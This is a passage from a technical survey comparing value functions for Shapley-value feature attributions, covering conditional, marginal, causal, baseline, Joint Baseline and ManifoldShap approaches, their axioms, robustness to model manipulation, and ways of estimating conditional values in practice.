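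Some criticism of conditional removal rests on a similar assumption in the opposite direction, that the value function is supposed to describe interventions. Rozenfeld shows that, with two features, conditional attributions are the average of the results when $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and when $X_2$ affects $X_1$. He concludes that conditional removal mistakes correlation for causation and is therefore unsound. The objection fails without that assumption, because conditional expectations are not causal claims. Wet umbrellas, for example, are good evidence of rain even though they do not cause it.

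Defenders of consistency can accept that interventional values are coherent and still argue that the Shapley formula should compare an estimate about real cases only with other such estimates. The interventional value of 0.70 is not an estimate about real cases, because it gives the input $(1,0)$ a weight of 0.5, although only a fifth of cases with $X_1 = 1$ have $X_2 = 0$.

This argument is better than the charge of incoherence, which holds interventional values to a standard they were never meant to meet. But it still depends on what users want to know, and someone testing how a program responds to its inputs can reject it.

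### Testing against a known answer

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two rules in experiments with linear models,

$$f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j.$$

They took the correct attribution for feature $j$ to be $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In one set of simulations, they drew three or ten features from normal distributions with random correlations and set some of the coefficients to zero. Another experiment used a dataset of smartphone recordings of people's daily activities, with 10,299 records and 561 features. They repeatedly picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three.

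Marginal attributions came closer to the correct answer in both settings. In the simulations, they were especially precise for features with a coefficient of zero.

However, the answer they treated as correct is the marginal attribution. In a linear model, setting feature $j$ changes the average output by $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ whichever other inputs are already set, so the Shapley formula under marginal removal gives this amount. The marginal attributions could differ from this answer only through estimation error, while the conditional ones also differed because they are defined differently. The experiments show how far apart the two rules can be, but not which one is right. The census experiment by Covert and colleagues had the same problem in reverse, since its standard for correctness assumed conditional removal.

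### Off-distribution inputs

Marginal removal combines values from different cases, so it can produce inputs that no real case would have. Rozenfeld gives the example of a driving licence holder who is too young to drive. Models are not trained on such *off-distribution inputs*, so their outputs for them may be arbitrary.

In *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) consider this the clearest reason to avoid marginal removal. To measure the problem, they generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. They trained a standard outlier detector, which identified the unusual points with perfect accuracy.

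These points are unusual because their first five features disagree with the rest. Frye and colleagues therefore counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest attributions. Under marginal removal, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at very low noise and two-thirds at the highest noise level. The error rate was much lower under conditional removal.

The errors arise because marginal removal itself creates outliers. Suppose the three known features are all readings of 1. About half the time, marginal removal fills in the other 17 from a point whose hidden value is 0. The detector correctly identifies the mixture as an outlier, even though the three known values are not unusual.

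This is better evidence than the experiments with linear models, because Frye and colleagues did not define the correct answer as a conditional attribution. But they asked which features make a point unusual, which is a question about the data. The marginal attributions may still describe the detector correctly, because it does respond to the artificial mixtures.

Frye and colleagues found another problem with marginal removal when they averaged attributions over a dataset to measure how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy. They trained a neural network on closely correlated physical measurements of abalone, a kind of shellfish, to classify each animal as older or younger than the median age. Marginal removal gave one measurement a large negative score, which would suggest that it made the model less accurate. Frye and colleagues explain such scores by the weight that marginal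 removal gives to combinations of feature values that are rare in the data.

The objection is still current. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for conditional Shapley values, calls marginal values misleading when features are highly dependent. Gnasso makes a similar point about off-distribution inputs, but accepts that marginal removal has a principled causal interpretation.

Rozenfeld replies that extrapolation is a practical problem, not a flaw in the theory. The derivation does hold however the model behaves on unfamiliar inputs, and more data can help where real cases are rare. But no amount of data can determine what a model should output for an impossible case. For such cases, marginal removal accurately describes behaviour that may have no meaning. That behaviour can still matter to someone testing a model's robustness. Janzing and colleagues mention image classifiers that fail after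 tiny changes to an image as one reason for studying how models use their inputs.

Consistency and avoiding off-distribution inputs are separate properties. All four inputs in the running example occur in the data, but marginal removal is still inconsistent. Product-of-marginals removal is consistent with a distribution of its own, yet it can produce even more impossible combinations. The off-distribution objection therefore supports choosing $p(X)$ as the reference distribution, but it does not support the more general requirement that removal be consistent with some distribution.

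### Should an explanation distinguish identical predictions?

If two features are always equal, a program that returns $x_1$ and a program that returns $x_2$ give the same output on every input that occurs. For the input $(1,1)$, conditional removal gives each feature 0.25 whichever program we explain. Marginal removal gives 0.5 to the feature that the program reads and 0 to the other.

When features obey a constraint, such as always being equal, there are many ways to write a model that produces the same outputs on real data. Frye and colleagues think all these versions should get the same explanations, but marginal attributions depend on which version the developer uses. They also warn that developers could exploit this to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature.

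The same problem affects features that are only nearly equal. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, consider the family of models

$$f_\alpha(x) = (1+\alpha)x_1 + (1-\alpha)x_2 + x_3,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, all features have mean zero, and the first two measure the same quantity with small independent errors. Every $\alpha$ gives almost the same predictions. Marginal removal attributes $(1+\alpha)x_1$ to the first feature and $(1-\alpha)x_2$ to the second. The two features therefore get similar credit when $\alpha = 0$, but the second gets none when $\alpha = 1$. The conditional attributions stay close to $x_1$ and $x_2$ throughout.

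Miroshnikov and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If two models differ only slightly on real data, their conditional Shapley values can differ only slightly on average. Marginal values have no such guarantee when features are strongly dependent. A company that regularly retrains its model could therefore see its marginal explanations change a lot while its predictions hardly change.

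Marginal attributions can even be nonzero for a model whose output never varies in practice. Suppose a program returns 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, and 0 otherwise. If the features are exact copies of each other, the output is 0 in every real case. For the input $(1,1)$, marginal removal still gives 0.25 to the first feature and −0.25 to the second. Miroshnikov and colleagues construct a similar example with continuous features.

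Conditional removal has its own drawback, which is that it splits credit among copies of a feature. If a program returns one binary feature and the dataset also contains nine exact copies of it, each of the ten receives only 0.05, whereas the feature would receive 0.5 without the copies. Miroshnikov and colleagues warn that when an important contribution is divided among dependent features, each share can look negligible, and they suggest explaining such features as a group.

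The difference between the two programs matters only if something could make the features diverge. Suppose the features are readings from two thermometers that have always agreed. A doctor who wants to know why a patient's risk score is high needs to know about the fever, but not which thermometer the program reads. An engineer who has time to service only one thermometer needs to know which one the program reads, because a fault in the other would not affect the output. Past cases cannot help the engineer, since the two programs agree on all of them. The engineer can distinguish the programs by their outputs only by trying inputs that have never occurred, as marginal removal does.

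### When features cause one another

Marginal removal follows from an intervention that changes an input and nothing else. Interventions in the world often change other things too. If someone enters a different season into a program that predicts bicycle rentals, the temperature field stays the same, but a real change of season would also change the temperature.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, take these wider effects into account by dropping the distinction between true features and inputs. Their value function is still

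$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)],$$

but the intervention now acts on the real features, so it can change the distribution of the removed ones. A feature can have a *direct* effect, because the program reads its value, and an *indirect* effect through other features. Marginal removal includes only direct effects.

Suppose a model outputs $\beta x_2$ regardless of $X_1$, both features have mean zero, and the expected value of $X_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. Marginal removal attributes nothing to $X_1$, and conditional removal attributes $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ to it, whatever the causal relationship between the features. Causal Shapley values attribute $\alpha\beta x_1/2$ to $X_1$ if it affects $X_2$, and nothing otherwise.

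The running example gives different results for the four causal structures that Heskes and colleagues consider.

| Why the features are dependent | $v(\{1\})$ | $v(\{2\})$ | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ affects $X_2$ | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| $X_2$ affects $X_1$ | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Something else affects both | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Each affects the other | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

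If $X_1$ affects $X_2$, setting $X_1$ to 1 makes $X_2 = 1$ more likely, so $v(\{1\})$ is the conditional value of 0.82. If $X_1$ does not affect $X_2$, $v(\{1\})$ is the marginal value of 0.70. Interventional attributions match those of marginal removal when the features have a common cause and those of conditional removal when the features affect each other.

The first two rows match the tree-path rule for trees that split on the causal feature first. No joint distribution has these values as its conditional probabilities, but they correctly describe interventions if the causal assumptions are true. The tree-path rule does not have this justification in general, because a tree need not split on causes before their effects.

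Heskes and colleagues tested their method on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with a day in December. Both were about 13 degrees Celsius, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each. Marginal removal explained the two predictions in almost the same way, mainly by temperature. Causal Shapley values also credited the season, which distinguished a cool day for October from a warm day for December.

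Conditional removal can take account of such relationships, but not their direction. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a simulation in which age influences salary only through education and seniority. Marginal removal gives age no credit. Conditional removal treats a person's education as evidence about their age, although giving someone a degree cannot make them older. Its attributions were closer to the causal ones than marginal removal's were, but still differed significantly from them.

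A user cannot determine the right causal structure from the model and the data distribution, since all four rows of the table share both. The user has to supply it. Heskes and colleagues ask for a partial causal ordering of the features, and for a judgement about whether features at the same level have a common cause or affect one another. Parafita and colleagues require a complete causal graph. Even when the graph is known, researchers disagree about the right value function. *Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) criticizes both conditional and causal Shapley values for "causal reversion", because they evaluate some features in a way that does not follow the process that generated the data.

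## Do other sets of axioms single out other value functions?

Consistency singles out conditional removal once the input distribution is fixed. Other researchers have started from different axioms and proved that a different value function is the only one that satisfies them.

### Axioms on the model: Baseline Shapley

Sundararajan and Najmi place their axioms on the model $f$ instead of on $v$ to rule out credit for features the model never uses. They consider methods that take $f$, the input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, and produce attributions that add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. They require these methods to satisfy five properties.

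- *Dummy*: a feature that $f$ never uses gets zero.
- *Linearity*: if $f$ is a weighted sum of two models, so are its attributions.
- *Symmetry*: if $f$ treats two features alike, and the two have equal values in $x$ and in $x'$, they get the same amount.
- *Affine scale invariance*: changing a feature's units or zero point, for example from Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change its attribution.
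- *Demand monotonicity*: if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising its value in $x$ never lowers its attribution.

Apart from minor technical conditions, *Baseline Shapley* is the only method that has all five. It applies the Shapley formula to baseline removal, $v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$.

The proof turns the problem into one from economics, where people who demand different amounts of a service must share its cost. Affine scale invariance lets us move the baseline to zero and make every feature of $x$ non-negative. Costs never fall as demand rises, but a model's output can fall as a feature rises, so Sundararajan and Najmi add a linear function to $f$ that is steep enough to make the sum non-decreasing. By linearity, the attributions for $f$ are those for the sum minus those for the linear function. The sum and the linear function each define a cost-sharing problem, and Eric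 Friedman and Hervé Moulin proved in 1999 that only one way of sharing costs satisfies these axioms.

If *proportionality* replaces demand monotonicity, the axioms single out Integrated Gradients instead of Baseline Shapley. Proportionality requires attributions to be proportional to the features' values when the baseline is zero and the model depends only on the sum of its features. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's rate of change along a straight line from $x'$ to $x$. For $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)^3$, the input $(5,1)$ and a baseline of zero, it divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1, while Baseline Shapley divides it into 170 and 46. The case for Baseline Shapley therefore depends on preferring demand monotonicity to proportionality, and neither is obviously more important.

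The theorem also leaves the baseline open. In the running example, the choice can change everything about the attributions for $(1,1)$.

| Baseline | Probability of this input | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| $(0,1)$ | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.4 |
| $(1,1)$ | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

Sundararajan and Najmi see the freedom to choose a baseline as useful. For example, if a lender rejects an applicant, a baseline with the applicant's age gives age no credit, so the explanation covers only what the applicant could change. They admit that choosing a baseline takes effort and that sometimes no choice stands out. They then suggest averaging over baselines from the data, which is marginal removal. Weighting the rows above by their probabilities gives the marginal attributions, 0.26 and 0.16. Averaging preserves dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity,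 and also symmetry if the distribution treats the two features alike.

This theorem does not contradict the one by Covert and colleagues, because the two theorems cover different sets of candidates. A method that takes only $f$, $x$ and $x'$ as input cannot calculate conditional probabilities under $p(X)$, because it has no access to the data distribution.

### Axioms on the value function: Joint Baseline Shapley

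Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, let the value function depend on both the model and the data distribution. Their main concern was manipulation. A developer could change a model only where data are rare, which would leave nearly all its real predictions intact but could transform its explanations. They call a value function *robust* if there is a constant $T$ such that, for any two models $f_1$ and $f_2$,

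$$\max_x |f_1(x) - f_2(x)|\,p(x) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{implies} \quad |v_{f_1}(S) - v_{f_2}(S)| \le T\varepsilon$$

for every coalition. The condition on the left allows large changes to the model only where $p(x)$ is small.

Baseline removal fails because it may evaluate the model at a rare input, and conditional removal fails too. Suppose that $X_2 = 1$ in one case in a thousand, and a developer raises the model's output by 1 in those cases. Then $\varepsilon$ is at most 0.001, but $F(x_2 = 1)$ rises by 1. The ratio of this rise to $\varepsilon$ grows without limit as $X_2 = 1$ becomes rarer, so no $T$ is large enough. Miroshnikov and colleagues' stability result for conditional attributions still holds, because it concerns the average over real inputs, in which rare inputs have little weight.

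Yeh and colleagues list robustness with six other axioms.

- *Linearity*: $v$ is linear in $f$, and mixing two distributions mixes their value functions in the same proportions.
- *Symmetry*: if $f$, $p$, $x$ and $x'$ all treat two features alike, adding either one to a coalition gives the same value.
- *Dummy*: a feature that affects neither $f$ nor $p$ makes no difference to $v$.
- *Null player*: $v(\varnothing)$ depends only on $f(x')$ and $p(x')$.
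- *Efficiency*: $v(D) - v(\varnothing) = f(x)p(x) - f(x')p(x')$.
- *Set relevance*: $v(S)$ depends only on $f$ and $p$ at inputs where the features in $S$ have the values $x_S$.

Their theorem states that only one value function satisfies all seven:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})\,p(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}}).$$

They call the resulting attributions *Joint Baseline Shapley*. The proof has four steps.

1. By set relevance, we can hold the features in $S$ at $x_S$ inside both $f$ and $p$ without changing $v(S)$.
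2. The altered functions ignore those features, so by the dummy axiom $v(S)$ equals their $v(\varnothing)$.
3. By the null-player axiom, this depends only on the altered functions at the baseline. Their values there are $a = f(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$ and $b = p(x_S, x'_{\bar{S}})$.
4. By linearity, $v(S)$ is proportional to both $a$ and $b$, so it is $Cab$ for some constant $C$. Efficiency makes $C$ equal 1.

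Yeh and colleagues remark that uniqueness up to a constant does not need robustness, symmetry or efficiency. But step 4 assumes that multiplying $p$ by any positive number multiplies $v$ by the same number, and the rescaled $p$ is no longer a probability distribution. If linearity covers only mixtures whose weights add up to 1, step 4 allows any $v(S) = a(c + kb)$ with constants $c$ and $k$. Ordinary baseline removal is the case $c = 1$, $k = 0$. Robustness is then needed to exclude it. Where $b = 0$, a developer can change $a$ freely without increasing $\varepsilon$, so $v$ must not depend on $a$ there, and $c$ must be 0. Efficiency would also exclude baseline removal, but only because it already assumes that the total to divide up is a difference in $f \times p$.

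### What the product explains

With the baseline $(0,0)$, the values for the input $(1,1)$ in the running example are as follows.

| Known features | Input evaluated | $f$ | $p$ | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $(0,0)$ | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| $X_1 = 1$ | $(1,0)$ | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| $X_2 = 1$ | $(0,1)$ | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| Both | $(1,1)$ | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 |

The attributions are 0.17 and 0.15. With all features known, the value is 0.36 but the model's output is 0.9, so this value function is not a subset extension of $f$, and Proposition 6 does not apply to it.

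The four values are the joint probabilities of each input and $Y = 1$. The consistent values come from the same probabilities, but divided by the probability of the known features. That division makes conditional removal fragile, because dividing by a small probability magnifies changes to the model at rare inputs. Joint Baseline Shapley avoids the division, but its values then depend on how common an input is as well as on what the model predicts for it. For a model that always outputs 0.5, the first feature still gets an attribution of −0.15 at $(1,0)$, because $(1,0)$ is rarer than the baseline.

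Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, give a more striking example. Let two features be independent and standard normal, and let $f(x) = \exp(x_1^2/2)$. Then

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-x_2^2/2}.$$

The model uses only $x_1$, but the product depends only on $x_2$. Joint Baseline Shapley therefore gives all the credit to $x_2$, which the model does not use. This attribution satisfies the dummy axiom of Yeh and colleagues, which applies only to features that affect neither $f$ nor $p$.

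The method does resist manipulation in practice. Yeh and colleagues trained a network, deliberately biased by sex, to predict from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. They then retrained it to reverse the effect of sex on off-distribution inputs while leaving over 99% of its test predictions unchanged. The importance of sex fell sharply under baseline and marginal removal and by more than half under conditional removal, but only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley. However, for one of the two conditional estimates, they tampered with the surrogate model, which assumes the attacker also controls the explanation software.

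Their deletion test on 50 photographs is circular in the same way as the MNIST experiment. When they measured how fast the model's output fell, baseline removal scored best, at 0.504 against 0.549 for Joint Baseline Shapley (lower is better). When they measured the output times the density, Joint Baseline Shapley did better, at 0.207 against 0.27.

### Intervening within a region: ManifoldShap

Taufiq and colleagues prefer interventional attributions but want to ignore the model's behaviour on off-distribution inputs. Their value function, *ManifoldShap*, sets the known features and then averages only over inputs inside a chosen region $Z$:

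$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\ X \in Z\bigr].$$

If setting one feature doesn't change the others, this is marginal removal with the inputs outside $Z$ discarded. $Z$ could contain every input whose density exceeds a threshold, or it could be the smallest set that holds, say, 99.9% of the probability. In practice, a classifier that separates real inputs from artificial ones can mark the boundary of $Z$.

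Taufiq and colleagues also define robustness differently. If two models differ by at most $\delta$ inside a region, their values must differ by at most $T\delta$, whatever the models do outside it. ManifoldShap satisfies this with $T = 1$ for its own region and any larger one. Conditional and marginal removal fail for every region with probability below 1, because both average over some real inputs outside it. Joint Baseline Shapley also fails, because an unlimited change to the model can outweigh a small density. If $Z$ contains the inputs with density above $\epsilon$, ManifoldShap also meets Yeh and colleagues' definition, with $T = 1/\epsilon$.

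No uniqueness theorem supports ManifoldShap. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among rules that average $f$ over some distribution and are robust on $Z$, none uses a distribution closer to the interventional one than ManifoldShap does. They measure closeness by *total variation distance*, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. But other rules can match it, because any distribution confined to $Z$ that gives each input there at least its interventional probability is equally close.

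In the running example, suppose $Z$ contains only the two common inputs, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. For $(1,1)$, $v(\varnothing)$ is 0.5 and the value of every other coalition is 0.9, so each feature gets 0.2. These values are consistent with a distribution that makes the two inputs equally likely. If $Z$ contains all four inputs, ManifoldShap is the same as marginal removal, and no $q(X)$ fits its values. So whether ManifoldShap is consistent depends on the region $Z$.

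The region also affects the dummy property. If the model returns $x_1$, and $Z$ again contains only $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, ManifoldShap gives 0.25 to each feature, including the unused $x_2$, as conditional removal does when the features are copies. Taufiq and colleagues guarantee zero for an unused feature only if membership of $Z$ does not depend on it. They defend the exception by pointing out that another model could use the feature and still give identical outputs throughout $Z$.

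They tested these trade-offs with a model that returns the first of two features whose correlation is 0.85. They then made the second feature also affect the output, but only outside a region holding 99.9% of the probability. The table shows how often each method ranked the second feature above the first, across 500 cases.

| Value function | Original model | Changed model |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | Over 50% |
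| Conditional | Over 30% | More than ManifoldShap |
| Joint Baseline, averaged over baselines | About 20% | More than ManifoldShap |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | About 10% |

The 4% is how much restricting the region worsens the results when nobody has tampered with the model. The results get worse as the region shrinks. With a correlation of 0.99, ManifoldShap behaved much like conditional removal.

They also built two classifiers, one for criminal defendants in Florida and one for crime in US communities, that used only race inside the region and artificial features correlated with race outside it. Marginal, conditional and averaged Joint Baseline attributions ranked an artificial feature first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never ranked an artificial feature first.

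This is good evidence that ManifoldShap can expose a hidden bias, but the conditions favoured it. The attack used the same region as ManifoldShap and changed the model outside it. Changes inside the region could still alter ManifoldShap's attributions substantially. The experiments also use the unmodified model's interventional attributions as the ground truth, so conditional removal is penalised for crediting correlated features, which it does by design.

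### Features that guarantee the output

In a more recent proposal, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) reject averages altogether. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* discusses a model with two independent binary features, each equally likely to be 0 or 1.

| $X_1$ | $X_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

When $X_1 = 1$, the output is 1 whatever $X_2$ is. Yet for the input $(1,1)$, the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 0.25. Conditional and marginal removal give the same result here, so the objection applies to both.

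Létoffé and colleagues propose three criteria. Attributions should not depend on the numbers that label the outputs, as long as different outputs stay distinguishable from the one being explained. The method should also work for classes that are not numbers. Finally, a feature should get zero exactly when it is *irrelevant*, meaning that it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the output. They propose

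$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if fixing } x_S \text{ guarantees the same output,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the example, the first feature now gets 1 and the second gets 0. However, the three criteria do not single out this function, because its opposite, which is 1 when the output is *not* guaranteed, also meets them. Using the opposite function reverses the sign of every attribution.

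The proposal has become a research programme. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts the function and attributes the flaws of SHAP scores solely to the earlier choice of value function. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, call the new results "corrected SHAP scores". In one of their examples, a classifier has classes numbered 0, 1, 4 and 7. The first feature alone guarantees the class, but its uncorrected SHAP score is 0, while another feature's is −0.5. Averaging class numbers makes little sense, so the example is weak evidence against averaging probabilities.

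The model in the table is a better objection, but its value function is only partly responsible for the zero attribution to $X_1$. Learning $X_1 = 1$ raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 if we learn it first, and lowers it from 1.25 to 1 if we learn it second. These averages are correct, but the Shapley formula combines the rise of 0.25 with the equal fall and returns zero. With the new function, the changes cannot cancel because learning more features never removes a guarantee.

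It also does not account for how likely inputs are, so a single impossible input can break a guarantee. For numerical outputs, the user must decide how close two outputs must be to count as the same. In the running example, a tolerance of 0.45 around the output of 0.9 gives all the credit to $X_1$, while a tolerance of 0.3 splits it evenly.

### Why no function has every property

No subset extension can have both the dummy property and robustness outside the region of real inputs. The two earlier programs, which return $x_1$ and $x_2$, agree on all real inputs because the two binary features are always equal. Robustness therefore requires the programs to have the same attributions. The dummy property requires zero for $x_2$ in the first program and for $x_1$ in the second, so every attribution must be zero. Since attributions add up to $v(D) - v(\varnothing)$, a subset extension would need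 $F(\varnothing) = 1$ to explain $(1,1)$ and $F(\varnothing) = 0$ to explain $(0,0)$, which is impossible because $F(\varnothing)$ is the same number for both inputs.

The table compares the value functions for arbitrary models and dependent features. It uses "robust to rare inputs" as Yeh and colleagues define it, and "robust outside a region" as Taufiq and colleagues define it.

| Value function | Equals $f$ when all features are known | Consistent with some $q(X)$ | Zero for features $f$ never uses | Robust to rare inputs | Robust outside a region | Extra choice |
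|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | Yes | Yes, $p(X)$ | No | No | No | None |
| Marginal | Yes | Only in special cases | Yes | No | No | None |
| Baseline | Yes | As a limit | Yes | No | No | Baseline |
| Joint Baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No | Baseline |
| ManifoldShap | Yes, inside the region | For some regions | For some regions | If the region excludes low densities | Yes | Region |
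| Guaranteed output | No | No | Yes | No | No | Tolerance, for numerical outputs |

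## Can consistent values be computed in practice?

The running example has two binary features and a known input distribution, so each conditional value takes one line of arithmetic. With real data, the distribution is unknown and there are far more values to find. Each of the $2^d$ coalitions of $d$ features has its own conditional distribution of the removed features, which depends on the values of the known features. The full coalition's value is the model's output and the empty coalition's value is the average output, so both are easy to compute. For a census dataset with 14 features, that leaves 16,382 coalitions.

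Matching data also become scarce as coalitions grow. If ten binary features were independent and evenly split, a dataset of 1,000 rows would have about one row per combination of values. Every estimator therefore has to use rows that differ from the one being explained.

### Matching and weighting rows

The simplest estimator finds the rows in the data that match the known values and averages the model's output over them:

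$$\hat F(x_S) = \frac{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[x^{(k)}_S = x_S]\, f(x^{(k)})}{\sum_k \mathbf{1}[x^{(k)}_S = x_S]}.$$

This works well for a few categorical features with many rows for each combination. It fails for continuous features, because two applicants seldom have exactly the same income. Suppose that $x$ is a row in the data and shares none of its feature values with any other row. Any single feature then identifies the row, so $\hat F(x_S) = f(x)$ for every coalition except the empty one. Only the first feature to arrive changes the value, and each feature is equally likely to be first. With $\bar f$ as the average output, every feature gets

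$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \bar f}{d}.$$

If the output is 0.9, the average is 0.5 and there are ten features, each feature gets 0.04, even if the model uses only one of them. Yeh and colleagues call this the main criticism of row matching. For a new input that matches no row, the formula divides zero by zero.

Yet row matching is perfectly consistent, because its values are the conditional expectations under the *empirical distribution*, which gives each row in the data the same probability. *CONTESTS* (2024), a paper on testing language models for consistency, similarly notes that conditional probabilities based on counts of word sequences always fit one joint distribution. Values can therefore be consistent even when the estimate of $p(X)$ is poor.

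Aas and colleagues relaxed the matching:

1. Measure the distance from $x$ to each row, using only the features in $S$ and allowing for their scales and correlations.
2. Turn each distance into a weight with a bell-shaped curve, so that closer rows count more.
3. Keep the rows with the largest weights until they hold, for example, 95% of the total.
4. Paste $x_S$ into these rows, run the model and take the weighted average.

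A very narrow curve comes close to row matching, and a very wide one gives marginal removal. The best width is a compromise that gets worse as more features are known, because fewer rows are close on all of them.

### Fitting a joint distribution

Another approach assumes a form for the whole input distribution. If the features are jointly normal (Gaussian) with mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the removed features are also normal given the known ones, with mean

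$$\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$$

and covariance

$$\Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{S \bar S}.$$

An analyst estimates $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from the data, draws values for the removed features from this distribution, and averages the model's outputs.

For a linear model, no draws are necessary, because the average output is the output at the average input. If $f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta^\top x$, then

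$$F(x_S) = \beta_0 + \beta_S^\top x_S + \beta_{\bar S}^\top\bigl[\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\,\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)\bigr].$$

Suppose $f(x) = 2x_1$, and both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. For the input $(1,1)$, $v(\varnothing) = 0$, $v(\{1\}) = 2$, $v(\{2\}) = 1.6$ and $v(\{1,2\}) = 2$. The attributions are 1.2 for $x_1$ and 0.8 for $x_2$. They are always linear in $x - \mu$, so an analyst can compute the sum over coalitions once and reuse the result for every input.

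Real features are often far from normally distributed. A *Gaussian copula* keeps each feature's observed distribution and assumes normality only for the dependence between features. It converts each value to its rank, converts the rank to the corresponding point on a normal curve, draws values for the removed features on that scale and converts them back. Both methods require categorical features to be encoded as numbers first.

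Generative models make weaker assumptions. *Conditional inference trees* split the data on the known features wherever a statistical test finds that the removed features depend on them. Values for the removed features are then drawn from rows in the same leaf as $x$, and each coalition needs a new tree. A *masked autoencoder* is a neural network that learns to fill in randomly hidden features, so one network can produce draws for all coalitions. Yeh and colleagues object that Frye and colleagues' version can also change the known features in its samples.

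### Learning the average directly

The value function needs only the average output, so we can skip the distribution and train a regression model to predict $f(X)$ from $X_S$. To see why this gives the conditional expectation, let $g(X_S)$ be any prediction and write its error as

$$f(X) - g(X_S) = \bigl[f(X) - F(X_S)\bigr] + \bigl[F(X_S) - g(X_S)\bigr],$$

where $F$ is conditional removal. Once $X_S$ is known, the second bracket is a fixed number and the first averages zero. Their product therefore averages zero, and squaring both sides gives

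$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - g(X_S))^2\bigr] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X) - F(X_S))^2\bigr] + \mathbb{E}\bigl[(F(X_S) - g(X_S))^2\bigr].$$

The choice of $g$ affects only the last term, which is zero when $g$ equals $F$.

A surrogate model does this for all coalitions at once. Each training step takes an input, hides a random set of its features, marks them as missing, and adjusts the surrogate to bring its prediction closer to $f(x)$. The total loss is a weighted sum of the losses for each coalition, so a flexible enough surrogate can minimize them all.

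This argument holds only if the choice of hidden features is independent of the input. Suppose the training procedure for the running example hides $X_2$ when it equals 1 and shows it when it equals 0. A surrogate given $X_1 = 1$ with $X_2$ missing will learn to output 0.9 instead of 0.82, because $X_2$ is missing only when it equals 1. L2X and INVASE, two methods that train a network to select the most informative features of each input, have this problem. REAL-X, a later method, avoids it by training on randomly chosen feature sets.

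Drawing every set with equal probability also works poorly when there are many features. With 100 features, about 96% of the sets have between 40 and 60 members, but the Shapley formula gives every size equal weight. Drawing the size first and then the members solves this.

An analyst with enough computing power can instead fit a separate regression for each coalition. Some methods also predict the real outcome $Y$ rather than the model's output, using either a new model for each coalition or one model trained throughout on incomplete inputs. These methods match conditional removal only if the models are optimal. For the earlier model that was wrong about $(1,1)$, a good model of $Y$ would give 0.58 for $X_1 = 1$, while a good surrogate would give the consistent value of 0.82.

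### When a surrogate memorizes its data

The derivation above averages over the true distribution, but training can only average over the available rows. For a given $x_S$, only rows with those exact values affect the training loss, and the prediction that minimizes their squared error is the mean of their outputs, as in row matching. Yeh and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that any surrogate that minimizes the training loss exactly has the same values as row matching. If the feature values are unique, the surrogate also gives every feature equal credit.

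Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that strong regularization, which penalizes complicated fits, can prevent this. Developers also commonly stop training when the error on held-out data begins to rise. The proposition implies little about new inputs, because the training loss does not determine the surrogate's output for values absent from the data. But it shows that lowering the training loss can make the explanations worse, so analysts should judge a surrogate on held-out inputs.

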